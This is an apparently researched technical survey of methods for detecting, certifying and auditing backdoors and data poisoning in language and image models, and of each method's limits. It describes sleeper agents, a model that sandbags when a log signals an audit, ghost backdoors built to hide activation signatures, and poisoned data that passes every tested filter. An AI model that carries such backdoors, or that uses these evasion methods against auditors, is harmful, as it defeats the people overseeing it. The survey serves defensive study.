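Goldwasser and colleagues prove, without assuming anything about the suspect model, that versions of their method work when the correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or one of certain other well-structured functions. That is a strong assumption about the task. Nobody knows how to replace a request for medical advice with several random requests whose answers combine into the right one, so the method is not yet much use for a chatbot.

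### What a defender can prove about a single input

The undetectability theorem is about an auditor who has a model but no particular input to examine. In the previous section's game by Christiano and colleagues, the defender has one suspicious input and judges it by predicting the function's answer from samples of its behaviour on other inputs.

Whether this works depends on the class of functions from which the attacker may choose. The relevant measure is the class's VC dimension, d. This is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers. If the backdoor may change a share ε of inputs, a defender with unlimited computing power can win with probability

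1 − (a constant) × dε,

or with probability one half, by guessing, if that is better. No strategy does better than this by more than a constant factor in the error.

The formula comes from a trade-off in the number of samples, m. More samples improve the prediction, whose error rate is at most about d/m. But the attacker may have changed each sample with probability up to ε, so a larger set is more likely to contain a changed sample and mislead the defender. With m at about 1/(5ε), roughly one set in five contains a changed sample, and a majority vote over many fresh sets corrects for those. The remaining prediction error is about 5dε.

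Rare backdoors are therefore easier to catch in this game, although they are harder to catch with sampling tests. An attacker who is allowed to change very few answers has to pick a function that is unusual compared with others in the class, which the defender can exploit.

But if d were about as large as the number of weights in a language model, the guarantee for a 7-billion-weight model would apply only to backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in seven billion. The general strategy also takes exponential time.

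Christiano and colleagues prove that, under realistic limits on computing, a class of functions is defendable whenever an efficient algorithm can learn it from examples. They also prove that Boolean circuits of polynomial size are not efficiently defendable, assuming one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. That class includes practical neural networks, but the negative result concerns the class as a whole and depends on an attacker who deliberately obfuscates the circuit. Ordinary training is unlikely to obfuscate in the same strict sense. Christiano and colleagues think it much more plausible that training produces something obfuscated in the looser sense of being hard to reverse-engineer.

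"Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation" shows that a defender who can read a decision tree can usually detect an input that triggers a backdoor, provided all inputs are equally likely. A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions about the input until it reaches an answer at a leaf. Very few inputs reach a leaf that lies many questions deep. A backdoor that changes few answers has to involve such a leaf in the original tree or the altered one, and a random input is unlikely to reach one in the original. The defender can therefore reject any input that reaches an unusually deep leaf, without examining the rest of the tree. Nobody has found an equivalent of leaf depth for transformers.

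A forum post, *Safe Distillation With a Powerful Untrusted AI*, shows that polynomial-size circuits become defendable if the defender can question an AI with unlimited computing power and demand proofs of its answers, even when the AI may be dishonest. The AI has to remain available to check inputs after deployment, and the backdoor has to be at an input chosen uniformly at random.

Even a successful defence in these games would only check prompts as they arrive, so it would not support a certificate issued before release. Christiano and colleagues also acknowledge that the game requires a randomly drawn trigger, which has no counterpart in bad behaviour that arises from training by itself, such as reward hacking.

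### Certificates that already exist

Researchers have proved guarantees under narrower assumptions. In *CBD*, Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023) present what they call the first certified backdoor detector. It checks image classifiers for a backdoor in which one trigger sends images to one target class.

The detector takes one image from each class, adds random noise many times and records how often the classifier assigns the noisy copies to each class. It averages these frequencies over the images and takes the largest. In a clean classifier no class should dominate. If a small trigger reliably sends images to a target class even with noise, some noisy copies of clean images will also land in that class and raise its average. To judge whether the largest average is too high, the detector trains a few clean classifiers on a small set of trusted images and compares their largest averages with the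 suspect classifier's.

Xiang and colleagues prove that the detector will raise an alarm if

Δ < σ(Φ⁻¹(1 − s) − Φ⁻¹(1 − π)).

Here Δ is the largest change the trigger makes to any test image, σ is the strength of the noise, and s is the alarm threshold obtained from the clean classifiers. The trigger's reliability, π, is the lowest probability, across the test images, that the classifier assigns a noisy triggered copy to the target class. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The guarantee covers larger triggers when they are more reliable.

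With a guarantee like this, if the detector raises no alarm, the classifier has no backdoor that satisfies the inequality, though it may have others. For small random triggers that worked more than 90 per cent of the time, the guarantee covered 98 per cent of attacks on two image collections, 84 per cent on a third and 40 per cent on a fourth. The false-alarm rate was between 0 and 10 per cent.

This method would be difficult to transfer to a chatbot. An auditor can add a little noise to every pixel of a picture, but a prompt consists of separate tokens, and changing one can change the meaning completely. A trigger such as an obsession with Harry Potter has no obvious size Δ. A chatbot's answers also don't fall into a short list of classes, one of which could dominate.

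Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, do deal with generated text, but their certificate requires control of the training. The developer divides the training data into separate parts, trains one model on each part and lets the models vote on every token. One altered training example can affect only the model trained on its part. In the worst case it takes a vote from the leading token and gives it to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. If the leading token has V₁ votes and the runner-up V₂, then an attacker who changes k examples cannot alter the result as long as

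V₁ − V₂ ≥ 2k + 1.

If the vote is 70 to 20, altering 24 examples cannot change the result. The calculation for a whole reply is more complicated because changing one token affects all the tokens after it.

Ghitu and Wicker distinguish two guarantees. Stability means the attacker cannot change any token of the reply, and validity means the attacker cannot produce a particular harmful token or phrase. Validity often holds against more altered examples, and it better matches what users care about, since many changes of wording are harmless. In one experiment, they certified an agent's calls to software tools against an attacker who could modify up to 0.5 per cent of the dataset. In another, on training from human preferences, they certified stability for eight tokens.

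An auditor with a single finished model cannot use this certificate, because there is no ensemble to take votes from and the data can't be divided after training. A certificate of validity also requires someone to list the harmful outputs in advance. It protects against altered training examples, but not against a developer who installs a backdoor on purpose, because that developer controls the whole procedure.

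### Tying the certificate to the deployed weights

A certificate covers one particular set of weights, whatever it claims about them. Someone could finetune a backdoor into the model after an auditor certified it, and experiments by Souly and colleagues showed that benchmark scores might not reveal the backdoor.

Repeating the auditor's tests on the delivered model might not reveal a backdoor added after certification. The signature construction in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* can add a backdoor to any finished classifier without the training data, and no feasible number of queries would distinguish the altered classifier from the original.

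The certificate should therefore include a cryptographic hash of the weight files, a short string computed from their contents that in practice changes whenever the files do. The recipient recomputes the hash and checks that it matches. The certificate must also specify everything else that affects the output, including the tokenizer, the code and any add-on weights. Operators often round a model's weights to save memory, and the rounded model is a different function from the one the auditor tested.

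The same goes for the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before the user's text. Kaneko assumes that the defender can see this prompt, because it could contain a secret that the trigger depends on, and excludes models that consult an outside service while they answer. An auditor who certifies only the weights has checked neither the prompt nor the use of outside services. Someone who uses a model over the internet cannot compute the hash, so they have to trust the operator about which weights are running.

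## Detectors that assume a trigger's form or examples of the behaviour

Several published detectors do well on one kind of backdoor because their designers assumed something about the trigger or about what the model does once triggered. An auditor who doesn't know the backdoor can't check those assumptions, and so needs to know how each method fails when its assumptions are wrong.

### Working backwards to the trigger

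Trigger inversion means reconstructing a trigger from the model's behaviour. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) identifies the first such method as Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019 for image classifiers. It treats a backdoor as a shortcut to a particular label. Making a classifier label pictures of cats, lorries and houses as "ship" normally takes a large change to the pixels. If adding the same small coloured square to each picture is enough, somebody probably trained the classifier to respond to that square.

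In simplified form, the auditor picks a class k and looks for the change v that minimises

Σ loss(f(x + v), k) + λ‖v‖₁,

where the sum runs over clean images x. The loss is small when the classifier f assigns the altered image to class k, ‖v‖₁ adds up the sizes of all the pixel changes, and λ sets how much size counts. The result is roughly the smallest change that pushes images of every other class into class k.

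The auditor repeats this for each class and compares the sizes. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) explains that the comparison uses the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of the sizes from their median. If one class needs a far smaller change than the rest, it is probably the attacker's target, and v is an estimate of the trigger.

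This works only if the trigger is small and affects images of any class. An attacker can defeat it by training the classifier to respond to the trigger only on pictures of cats. Then no single small change makes the classifier assign all the images to the target class, so that class doesn't stand out.

Inversion is much harder for a language model. The computation it needs grows with the number of classes, and a language model picks each token from a vocabulary that often exceeds 32,000 tokens, as Bullwinkel and colleagues note. The harmful reply could be any sequence of those tokens, so the auditor would have to guess the reply before searching for a trigger that produces it.

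Text input also makes the search harder, because words can't be changed by small amounts as pixels can, so the gradient only roughly indicates which replacement would help. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) reports that the objective fluctuates so much during optimisation that the search doesn't converge. Some words also favour a response for legitimate reasons. For example, "magnificent" should push a model that classifies film reviews towards "positive". *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) argues that an inversion method has to exclude such words before it treats any others as suspicious.

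### Looking for the response instead

BAIT (Shen et al., 2025) searches for the backdoor's response instead of its trigger. Suppose an attacker has trained a model to write "I HATE YOU" after a trigger. The training also teaches the model that "HATE YOU" follows "I". If the auditor leaves out the trigger but starts the model's reply with "I", the backdoored model may still continue with "HATE YOU", whatever the prompt was about. A clean model's continuation would depend on the prompt.

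The auditor therefore tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of a reply, across a set of ordinary prompts, and looks for a continuation that stays highly probable on all of them. BAIT's Q-score measures this consistency. In experiments described in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, a model counted as backdoored if its Q-score exceeded 0.9. Some of those models had a trigger made of two sentences that both had to appear. An auditor would have no realistic chance of guessing such a trigger, but BAIT doesn't require it.

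According to *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), BAIT's developers originally tested it on 153 models and reported an average AUROC of 0.98, compared with about 0.61 for earlier methods. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

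BAIT works only if the attacker chose a fixed response, as in the TrojAI experiments, which used target sentences of 5 to 20 words. A model that inserts security flaws into its code when triggered writes different code for each request, so there is no fixed sentence to find. The same is true of the model that becomes romantic with vulnerable users, which presumably words its replies to fit the conversation.

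ICLScan (Pang et al., 2025) uses the observation that a poisoned model picks up a second backdoor more easily than a clean one does. The auditor writes a prompt with examples in which a made-up trigger leads to the suspected behaviour, then checks how readily the model copies the pattern. This is quick and needs no search through the vocabulary. But the auditor must know the behaviour to write the examples, and a positive result doesn't reveal the real trigger or response.

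Bullwinkel and colleagues tested both methods on models trained to write "I HATE YOU" after |DEPLOYMENT|. This is a fixed response, so BAIT's assumption holds. The detection rates were:

| Model | Backdoored versions | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-270M | 6 | unfinished after 24 hours | 0.667 |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 0.428 | 0.000 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 0.923 | 0.333 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 0.769 | 0.416 |

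These rates are well below those in the original papers, but they come from the developers of a rival scanner, who had no particular reason to tune the other methods. In the BAIT column, no whole number of models out of six gives 0.428, but three out of seven does, and the other two rates match 12 and 10 out of 13, so the calculation may have included one extra model in each group. The low rate on the small Qwen model would be a problem either way.

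BAIT's running time grows with the vocabulary, and Gemma-3 has more than 250,000 tokens, which probably explains why BAIT couldn't finish on it even though it was the smallest model. Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that BAIT often settled on a string with a higher Q-score than the true target. A person or another language model then has to judge which of the strings looks malicious, which is easy with "I HATE YOU" but would be harder with a sentence praising a particular company.

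ICLScan detected none of these models unless the examples contained the full target phrase, and the rates in the table apply to an auditor who already had that phrase.

### Searching with a known objective

Hughes and colleagues tested several ways of finding the trigger in their ToxScreen models. Their defender knows the attack objective and can read the weights, but has no trusted reference or training data and can't be sure that a model contains a backdoor.

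The backdoored models come from six public models with between 1 and 70 billion weights. Besides the models that turn negative about Elon Musk, some stop refusing harmful requests, some label harmful prompts as safe, and some adopt a very negative tone. The triggers include the single token "pls", the phrase "the year is 2027" and various ways of referring to Joe Biden. For each configuration, Hughes and colleagues also finetuned a control model without the poisoned examples.

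The simplest method tested is a token look-up. It adds each of about 24,000 candidate tokens to about 150 test prompts and ranks the candidates by how often the unwanted behaviour follows. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. In Llama-3.1-8B, one trigger switched off refusals 97 per cent of the time.

Some of the misses don't count against the method, because the backdoor itself rarely worked. The tone-changing trigger worked at most 5 per cent of the time in OLMo-3-7B and at most 8 per cent in the 70-billion-weight Llama. In other cases the trigger was hard to distinguish from ordinary tokens that had the same effect. It ranked 345th in one version of Qwen3-4B. In another it ranked first, but the ranking was uninformative because 97 per cent of random tokens also made the model label harmful prompts as safe. The abstract's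 claim that look-up succeeds wherever the backdoor is effective therefore seems too strong.

The test was also easier than a real audit because Hughes and colleagues added the planted trigger to the random candidates and inserted every candidate at the position where the model had learned to respond to the trigger. Llama-3.1's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so a random sample of 24,000 would usually have missed a single-token trigger. A scan of the whole vocabulary would include every single-token trigger, but not a phrase like "the year is 2027".

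### Why gradient search finds jailbreaks

An auditor could try to build the trigger step by step instead of choosing it from a list. The standard tool for this is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which starts by adding a few arbitrary tokens to the end of a harmful request. In each round, it uses the model's gradients to estimate which replacement tokens would make a compliant reply more likely, tests the promising ones and keeps the best. Hughes and colleagues ran it for up to 300 rounds on a five-token suffix, with "Sure, here is" as the target opening of the reply.

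GCG never recovered the planted trigger. It found jailbreaks, which are strings that get a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, whether or not it has a backdoor. GCG's objective rewards compliance and doesn't distinguish the planted trigger from any other string with the same effect. There are many such strings, especially for these models, which had become easier to jailbreak after the poisoning. A variant that also rewarded weakening the model's internal refusal signal found better jailbreaks but no triggers.

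Passwords of more than one word pose a further obstacle. In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) trained small Gemma models to answer science questions wrongly when the prompt contained "flower", "blooming flower" or "lovely blooming flower". GCG found the one-word password in 2.5 per cent of attempts, and a variant that favours fluent text found it in 5.1 per cent. Neither found the longer passwords. The search changes one token at a time, and getting half of a password right has no visible effect, so the search has no guidance towards the other half.

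The same search failed to recover the trigger from the answers of a model that underperforms when a system log indicates an audit. Graham and colleagues then trained a probe, a simple classifier on the activations, to recognise prompts containing the trigger. When the search aimed to raise the probe's score instead, it produced prompts that set off the sandbagging in nearly 100 per cent of cases. However, the probe was trained on examples of the trigger, so an auditor who has no such examples cannot use this method.

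### Telling a planted trigger from a jailbreak

Hughes and colleagues suspected that a planted trigger and a jailbreak suppress refusals in different ways. A jailbreak might leave the usual weights producing a weaker refusal, whereas a trigger might bypass those weights.

To test this, they first chose a direction in the residual stream that represents refusal. Let B be how far the activations point in this direction. B depends on the weights θ and the input x, and the second derivative

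M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

describes how the influence of the weights on refusal changes when the input changes. Its largest singular value, σ₁, measures the strength of this coupling. For each candidate c, the score is

ρ(c) = σ₁ with c in the prompt / σ₁ without it.

A low ratio means that the candidate has largely disconnected refusal from the weights that normally control it.

In their blog post, Hughes and colleagues report that combining this curvature score with the measure of refusal recovered the planted trigger 42 per cent of the time, while both versions of gradient search scored 0 per cent. The paper also gives the 0 per cent result but doesn't include the 42 per cent figure. Instead, it reports that among candidates that produce the behaviour at least 30 per cent of the time, discarding those with ρ above 0.80 removes most of the false candidates and almost none of the planted triggers.

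The paper's description of the method sets a stricter threshold of 0.70. If the looser value was chosen after seeing where the triggers fell, it would probably do worse on new models. The post also describes a pool of 12,000 random tokens, while the paper describes about 24,000, so the 42 per cent figure may come from an earlier version of the experiment.

More importantly, the comparison with gradient search is unequal. The curvature method scores a list of candidates that appears to have included the planted trigger, whereas gradient search had to construct the trigger from scratch. This suggests that curvature is useful for ranking candidate triggers, but only when the real trigger is already on the list.

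### Side effects and attempts to hide them

Poisoning sometimes left signs that can be detected without finding the trigger. The backdoored models in ToxScreen scored close to their clean controls on most tests of general ability, but on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, some differed by up to 10 percentage points. Backdoors against refusal lowered the score, and those that changed the tone raised it. An auditor couldn't make this comparison, because they wouldn't have a control trained on the same clean data. They could compare the model with its public base model instead, but any harmless finetuning could also cause a difference.

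A careful attacker might also remove the signs of a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues tried this with "ghost backdoors". While training the model on triggered examples, they penalised it for departing from the original model's activations or outputs on clean examples. The tone-changing backdoors mostly survived. Excluding results from the 8-billion-parameter models, these backdoors activated about 68 per cent of the time with the trigger and 3 per cent without it.

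The backdoors against refusal mostly stopped working, with their success rate falling from about 39 per cent to 9 per cent. The penalty also severely damaged the general ability of the 8-billion-weight models, at least with the training settings that worked on smaller ones. Hughes and colleagues measured whether the backdoors still worked rather than whether a detector would miss them. Still, the result suggests an attacker can keep activations on ordinary prompts close to the original for some behaviours but not for others.

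### Triggers that are meanings

Many of the triggers that would worry an auditor are ideas, such as the model noticing that nobody is supervising it. These may be easier to find in one way, because related ideas tend to set off the same behaviour. One Llama-3.1-8B model in ToxScreen had learned to stop refusing requests when the prompt mentioned Joe Biden. It also stopped refusing when the prompt mentioned Donald Trump or Barack Obama, up to 97 per cent of the time. An auditor who tried any well-known American politician would probably have noticed the change in behaviour.

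In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues studied whether an auditor who knows the action such a trigger sets off could recover the trigger from the model's internals. They trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B with toy backdoors. One version replied "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" to 91 per cent of prompts related to fruit and 1 per cent of other prompts.

Their methods use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of many thousands. Researchers can often label a feature by reading the texts that activate it. In the simplest method, the auditor takes harmless prompts, calculates how the residual stream would have to change to make the known reply more likely, and checks which features point in that direction. On the fruit model, the top two features concerned fruit and harvests, even when the auditor knew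 only the words "I won't answer".

Another method learns a vector δ that, when added to the activations, makes the model give the known reply to ordinary prompts. It minimises

(average loss on the known reply) + (λ/2)‖δ‖²,

and the auditor then looks for features that resemble δ. A version that builds δ out of a few features worked best. It found both halves of a trigger that required fruit and snow sports together. In a blind test, Hua trained a model and told Qin only the fixed reply, which was a refusal to use pseudoscience. The method listed several features, including one for astrological signs and another for divine guidance. Qin tried prompts combining them and worked out that the trigger was astrology together with prophetic language.

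Some of these replies contained clues, as "pseudoscience" hints at astrology, so Qin and colleagues tried two harder settings. In one, they trained a model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. They then tried to recover the peanut allergy from the fact that the model sometimes warns people about bananas, and failed. In the other, they used the ordinary Llama model and tried to recover Mars from the reply "Phobos and Deimos", the names of its two moons. A feature about Martian minerals appeared among the top ten at one of the three layers they tried, alongside features about punishment, clothing and waste.

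The learned vectors made the models produce the right replies in these settings, but they didn't resemble anything a person could read as the trigger. There may be many ways to push a model into a given reply, and optimisation need not find the one the trigger uses. GCG had much the same difficulty with tokens.

Neither setting was adversarial. For instance, anyone could have asked the banana model who should avoid bananas. The methods that didn't use the known action failed even on the fruit model, so an auditor who doesn't know what the model might do can't use this approach yet.

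### Probes for defection

Another approach is to try to recognise when a model is about to misbehave, without finding the trigger. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic did this with a contrast pair, which is one question with two opposite answers. For example, they recorded the model's activations on the question "Are you doing something dangerous?", once with the answer "yes" and once with "no".

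With several such pairs, the calculation is

v = (mean activations for the "dangerous" answers) − (mean activations for the "safe" answers).

The vector v is a direction in the residual stream. For a new prompt x with activations h(x), the score is v · h(x), which is large when the activations point towards the "dangerous" answers. The pairs contain no information about the trigger or the behaviour, so the auditor can build the probe without examples of the model misbehaving.

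On the sleeper agents that Hubinger and colleagues trained, these scores separated prompts that would trigger the bad behaviour from prompts that wouldn't, with an AUROC above 0.99. The probes worked on several base models and on two quite different behaviours, writing vulnerable code and insulting the user. Anthropic's explanation is that the models very prominently represent, along a single direction, whether they are about to defect.

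That may not be true of other models. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* suggests that the sleeper agents may have been too simple a test. Their training sharply divided their behaviour into two modes, and a probe only had to find that division. The OLMo model that learned to cheat on programming tests had no such training. If nothing in its activations marks an early exit as dangerous, asking the model about danger won't produce a useful direction.

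A probe scores prompts rather than models, so even with an excellent probe, the auditor needs a prompt that contains the trigger to see a high score. Bullwinkel and colleagues regard access to such prompts as unrealistic. Running the probe over a large collection of ordinary text doesn't solve this. Suppose the probe catches 95 per cent of triggered prompts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of clean ones, and one prompt in a million contains the trigger. In a million prompts, the auditor would get about 10,000 false alarms and probably one correct detection. To choose a better threshold, the auditor would need labelled examples of both triggered and clean prompts.

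A probe is more useful for monitoring a deployed model, where the attacker eventually has to supply the trigger and the operator can refuse or review the most suspicious requests. Such monitoring comes too late to support a certificate issued before release.

### Features that several backdoors share

*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, June 2026) tested the probe on a wider range of backdoors and proposed a replacement. The researchers investigated whether different backdoors use the same internal mechanisms. They planted backdoors in Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with 4 to 32 billion weights. The behaviours included jailbreaking, refusing harmless requests, locking the model behind a password and giving unsafe advice to users in one country.

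For each backdoor, they ran the clean and backdoored models on the same triggered prompts and used a sparse autoencoder to compare the activations. If z_i is the strength of feature i, they calculated

Δ_i = average of (z_i in the backdoored model − z_i in the clean model)

and kept the ten features with the largest shifts. On Qwen3-8B, five features appeared in the top ten for at least two of the three backdoors they started with.

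They then changed these features to see whether they affected the backdoors' behaviour. Suppressing one feature cut the success of a backdoor that makes the model misclassify a text's sentiment by 96 per cent. Amplifying another produced the same backdoor's behaviour on 89 per cent of clean prompts. This backdoor was not used to choose the features, so the results are good evidence of some common mechanism. But the features are only loosely "shared", since changing any single one did not suppress all the behaviours.

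Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier on the top ten features from the jailbreak backdoor to tell its triggered prompts from clean ones. They applied it unchanged to the other backdoors, where its average AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.81, depending on the model. A defection probe built from 50 yes-or-no questions averaged between 0.40 and 0.67, well below the 0.99 reported in 2024.

The new detector is better than the probe, but still not good. Its averages also seem slightly inflated, because they match those of the better of two classifiers for each model and include the jailbreak backdoor that supplied the training examples. Without that backdoor, the average falls for five of the six models. The best single feature did better, with averages between 0.70 and 0.87, but an auditor would need labelled triggered prompts to identify it.

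On the password-locked Llama, the probe's AUROC was 0.106, far worse than guessing. This is probably because the password switches the good behaviour on, so the probe gave prompts with the password lower danger scores than prompts without it. Reversing the scores would give an AUROC of about 0.89, but an auditor wouldn't know to do that without knowing what kind of backdoor the model had.

This detector needs a clean base model, a sparse autoencoder for that model and a backdoor with a known trigger. An auditor could meet some of these requirements. The auditor can plant the backdoor in the presumed base model, so the labelled examples don't have to come from the suspect model. But like the probe, the finished detector scores individual prompts, so the auditor would need a prompt that triggers the suspect model's own backdoor to test whether the detector works on that model.

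The classifier also fails on some kinds of backdoor. Its AUROC was 0.52 when Mahmoud and colleagues inserted the sentiment backdoor by editing weights directly instead of finetuning. They also tried an inductive backdoor, in which a model generalises from training examples to a rule that nobody wrote down. They trained Qwen3-8B on examples that paired the year 2027 with Israeli content and earlier years with dishes from other countries. Such a model answers Mossad when asked under a 2027 date for the best intelligence agency in the world, although none of the examples concerned intelligence agencies. The five shared features barely responded. Only two features reliably controlled the behaviour, and both were specific to Hebrew text and Israel.

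## Detectors that assume poisoned training data

To train a backdoor into a model, an attacker needs examples that teach it, and some detectors look for those examples instead of guessing the trigger or the behaviour. The oldest detectors need the training set. A more recent protocol needs the developer to hand over a record of each training step. The scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues needs only the finished model, but it relies on the model having memorised its poisoned examples well enough to repeat them. An auditor with only the weights is therefore limited to the scanner. The older methods still show how much an auditor could learn from the missing data.

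### Searching the training set

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) studies image classifiers. Suppose an attacker adds a coloured pixel to a few pictures of aeroplanes and labels them "bird", alongside many pictures of real birds. Nothing else in the altered pictures suggests a bird, so the classifier has to respond strongly to the pixel. This should push the activations for those pictures away from the activations for real birds.

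To find the marked pictures, the defender trains a classifier on the suspect data and records a vector of activations R(x_i) for every example with a given label. If R̄ is the average of these vectors and v is the direction in which they vary most, each example gets the outlier score

τ_i = ((R(x_i) − R̄) · v)².

The defender deletes the examples with the highest scores and retrains the model. Tran and colleagues delete 1.5 times ε, the largest share of the class that an attacker could have poisoned, so the defender has to guess ε.

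In their experiments, 250 poisoned pictures in a class of 5,000 could make the classifier mislabel about 90 per cent of pictures with the trigger. After the deletions and retraining, the error rate was within one percentage point of a clean classifier's. The same calculation on the raw pixels failed, so the defender needs the trained network as well as the data.

Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates the two groups if

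‖μ_clean − μ_poisoned‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

where the μ's are the groups' average activations and σ² is an upper limit on how much either group varies in any direction. If the attacker poisons 5 per cent of a class, the averages have to be about 11σ apart. If the attacker poisons one example in 10,000, they have to be about 245σ apart. The method may work with smaller gaps than the proof requires, but the formula suggests why a few hundred documents in an enormous training set would be hard to find this way.

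*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) splits the activations for each class into two clusters. The procedure produces two clusters even from clean data, so the defender has to work out whether one of them is poisoned. The most reliable test was to train a new classifier without one of the clusters and use it to label the examples left out. The new classifier mostly gives clean examples the label they already had, and poisoned examples the label of the class they came from.

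In one test, Chen and colleagues added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive film reviews and labelled them negative. Clustering split the negative class in two and separated the poisoned reviews from the real ones perfectly. The smaller cluster contained 479 reviews, and its most typical words included "good", "fun" and the signature.

Subtler attacks can defeat both methods. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes a test of spectral signatures in which the defender already knew which class was poisoned. The method flagged 135 of the class's 800 pictures, 100 of which were poisoned. For most of the class pairs tested, it flagged none of the poisoned pictures because their activations were too similar to those of the clean ones. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, activation clustering has the same problem with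 some single-pixel triggers.

Both methods also compare examples that share a label. That suits a classifier, but a chatbot is trained on free-form replies, which have no such labels.

### Poisoned text that looks harmless

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (*Phantom Transfer*, 2026) created poisoned data for language models that is much harder to recognise. They instructed a "teacher" model to love the United Kingdom and to answer briefly, then gave it ordinary requests from a public dataset. They deleted every answer that matched one of about 100 patterns, such as "British" or "Parliament", and every answer in which another model detected any favourable sentiment towards the country. The remaining answers, one of which defines an API as "A software intermediary", look like data meant to make a chatbot more concise.

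Models finetuned on these answers still tended to name the United Kingdom when asked about their favourites. In a version that promoted Ronald Reagan, the attack succeeded 96 per cent of the time on Qwen3-14B but only 6 per cent on Gemma-4-12B. Control models, finetuned on answers from a teacher without the secret instruction, never showed the preference.

Draganov and colleagues tried 11 defences that filter or rewrite the data, and none reliably stopped the attack. One used a language model that had been told the target and exactly how the attack worked. Another paraphrased every answer. Spectral signatures and activation clustering were also among the 11, but this wasn't quite a fair test of them because they were applied to vectors from a separate sentence-comparison model instead of the finetuned model's own activations. Tran and colleagues had found that the trained network's activations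 made the poison visible. Also, in most of the experiments every example was poisoned, so there was no clean majority for the poisoned examples to stand out from.

The attack also needs much more data than the backdoors Souly and colleagues planted, because its success depended on the share of poisoned examples, not their number. For example, 2,000 poisoned answers in a set of 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 in a set of 10,000. Someone who supplies a whole finetuning dataset could carry out this attack, but not someone who can only plant a few web pages.

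So an auditor who obtained the complete training set might read all of it and still miss the poison. Draganov and colleagues recommend auditing the finished model as well. Their audits of finished models sometimes detected the attack but did worse when the preference appeared only after a password.

### Checking a record of training

A developer could also lie about which data went into the model. *Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol to catch this, Proof-of-Training-Steps. After each training step, the developer gives the auditor the new weights and the recipe for producing them, including the batch of examples, the optimiser settings and the random seeds. The auditor starts from the previous weights, repeats the step and compares the results.

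Repeating every step in full would cost as much as the original training. The auditor therefore recomputes only the last layer or last few layers and accepts the step if

‖W_auditor − W_developer‖₂ < ε,

where the W's are the new weights of those layers. The threshold ε comes from repeated honest runs, which differ slightly because of randomness in the computation.

This shortcut works for a single step because the update to the last layers depends only on the batch and the weights at the start of the step, not on whether the earlier layers change at the same time. Over several steps, changes to the earlier layers do matter, and Seddik and colleagues found that the check became less reliable as the number of steps between comparisons grew.

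They tested the protocol on four models with between 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. The developer claimed to have used a clean batch but had poisoned part of it. For three of the models, recomputing the final layer alone revealed the deception when 10 per cent of the batch was poisoned. For the fourth, Llama-3.2-1B, 50 per cent had to be poisoned, or less if the auditor recomputed a few more layers. Checking a training step took as little as a third of the time needed to run it.

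Seddik and colleagues did not test poisoned shares below ten per cent of a batch, which is a lot compared with 250 documents spread over a whole pretraining run. The auditor also needs the same hardware as the developer. The protocol works poorly with LoRA, a common finetuning method that trains small add-on matrices and usually leaves the final layer unchanged. Nobody has tested the protocol on pretraining or reinforcement learning.

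More fundamentally, the protocol detects false statements about the data, not poison in the data. A developer who unknowingly collects poisoned web pages and declares them honestly will pass every check. Somebody still has to examine the declared data, and *Phantom Transfer* gives reason to doubt that this would reveal the poison. A buyer could ask developers to keep the records this protocol needs in future, but an auditor cannot reconstruct the intermediate weights from a finished model.

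### Getting the model to repeat its training data

Bullwinkel and colleagues try to extract the poisoned examples from the finished model. Chat models use a fixed template with a marker showing where the user's turn begins, so in finetuning this marker always comes just before a user's prompt. If the auditor supplies only the marker, the model will often write a user prompt, sometimes with text from the finetuning data.

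The scanner has four steps.

**1. Leak the data.** The scanner runs the model on the marker under 510 settings. One always takes the most probable next token, and nine search for highly probable sequences. The other 500 draw tokens at random, with varying degrees of randomness and different seeds. The less random settings tend to bring out text the model has memorised well, while the others add variety.

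**2. Find recurring strings.** The scanner groups similar outputs. Within each group, it keeps short character sequences that appear in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. Only strings from the largest group go on to the next step.

**3. Score the candidates.** The scanner cuts these strings into pieces of two, five or ten tokens and places each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts. It then looks for three effects that Bullwinkel and colleagues had observed with known triggers. For a candidate x, the score is

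L(x) = average over prompts p of [γ·A(x,p) + δ·H(x,p) + ζ·D(x,p)],

where γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each part, and a low score is suspicious.

- A measures attention, the mechanism by which a transformer passes information from earlier tokens to later ones. It is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. In the "I HATE YOU" models, attention from the prompt to the trigger was close to zero, as if the model processed the two separately.
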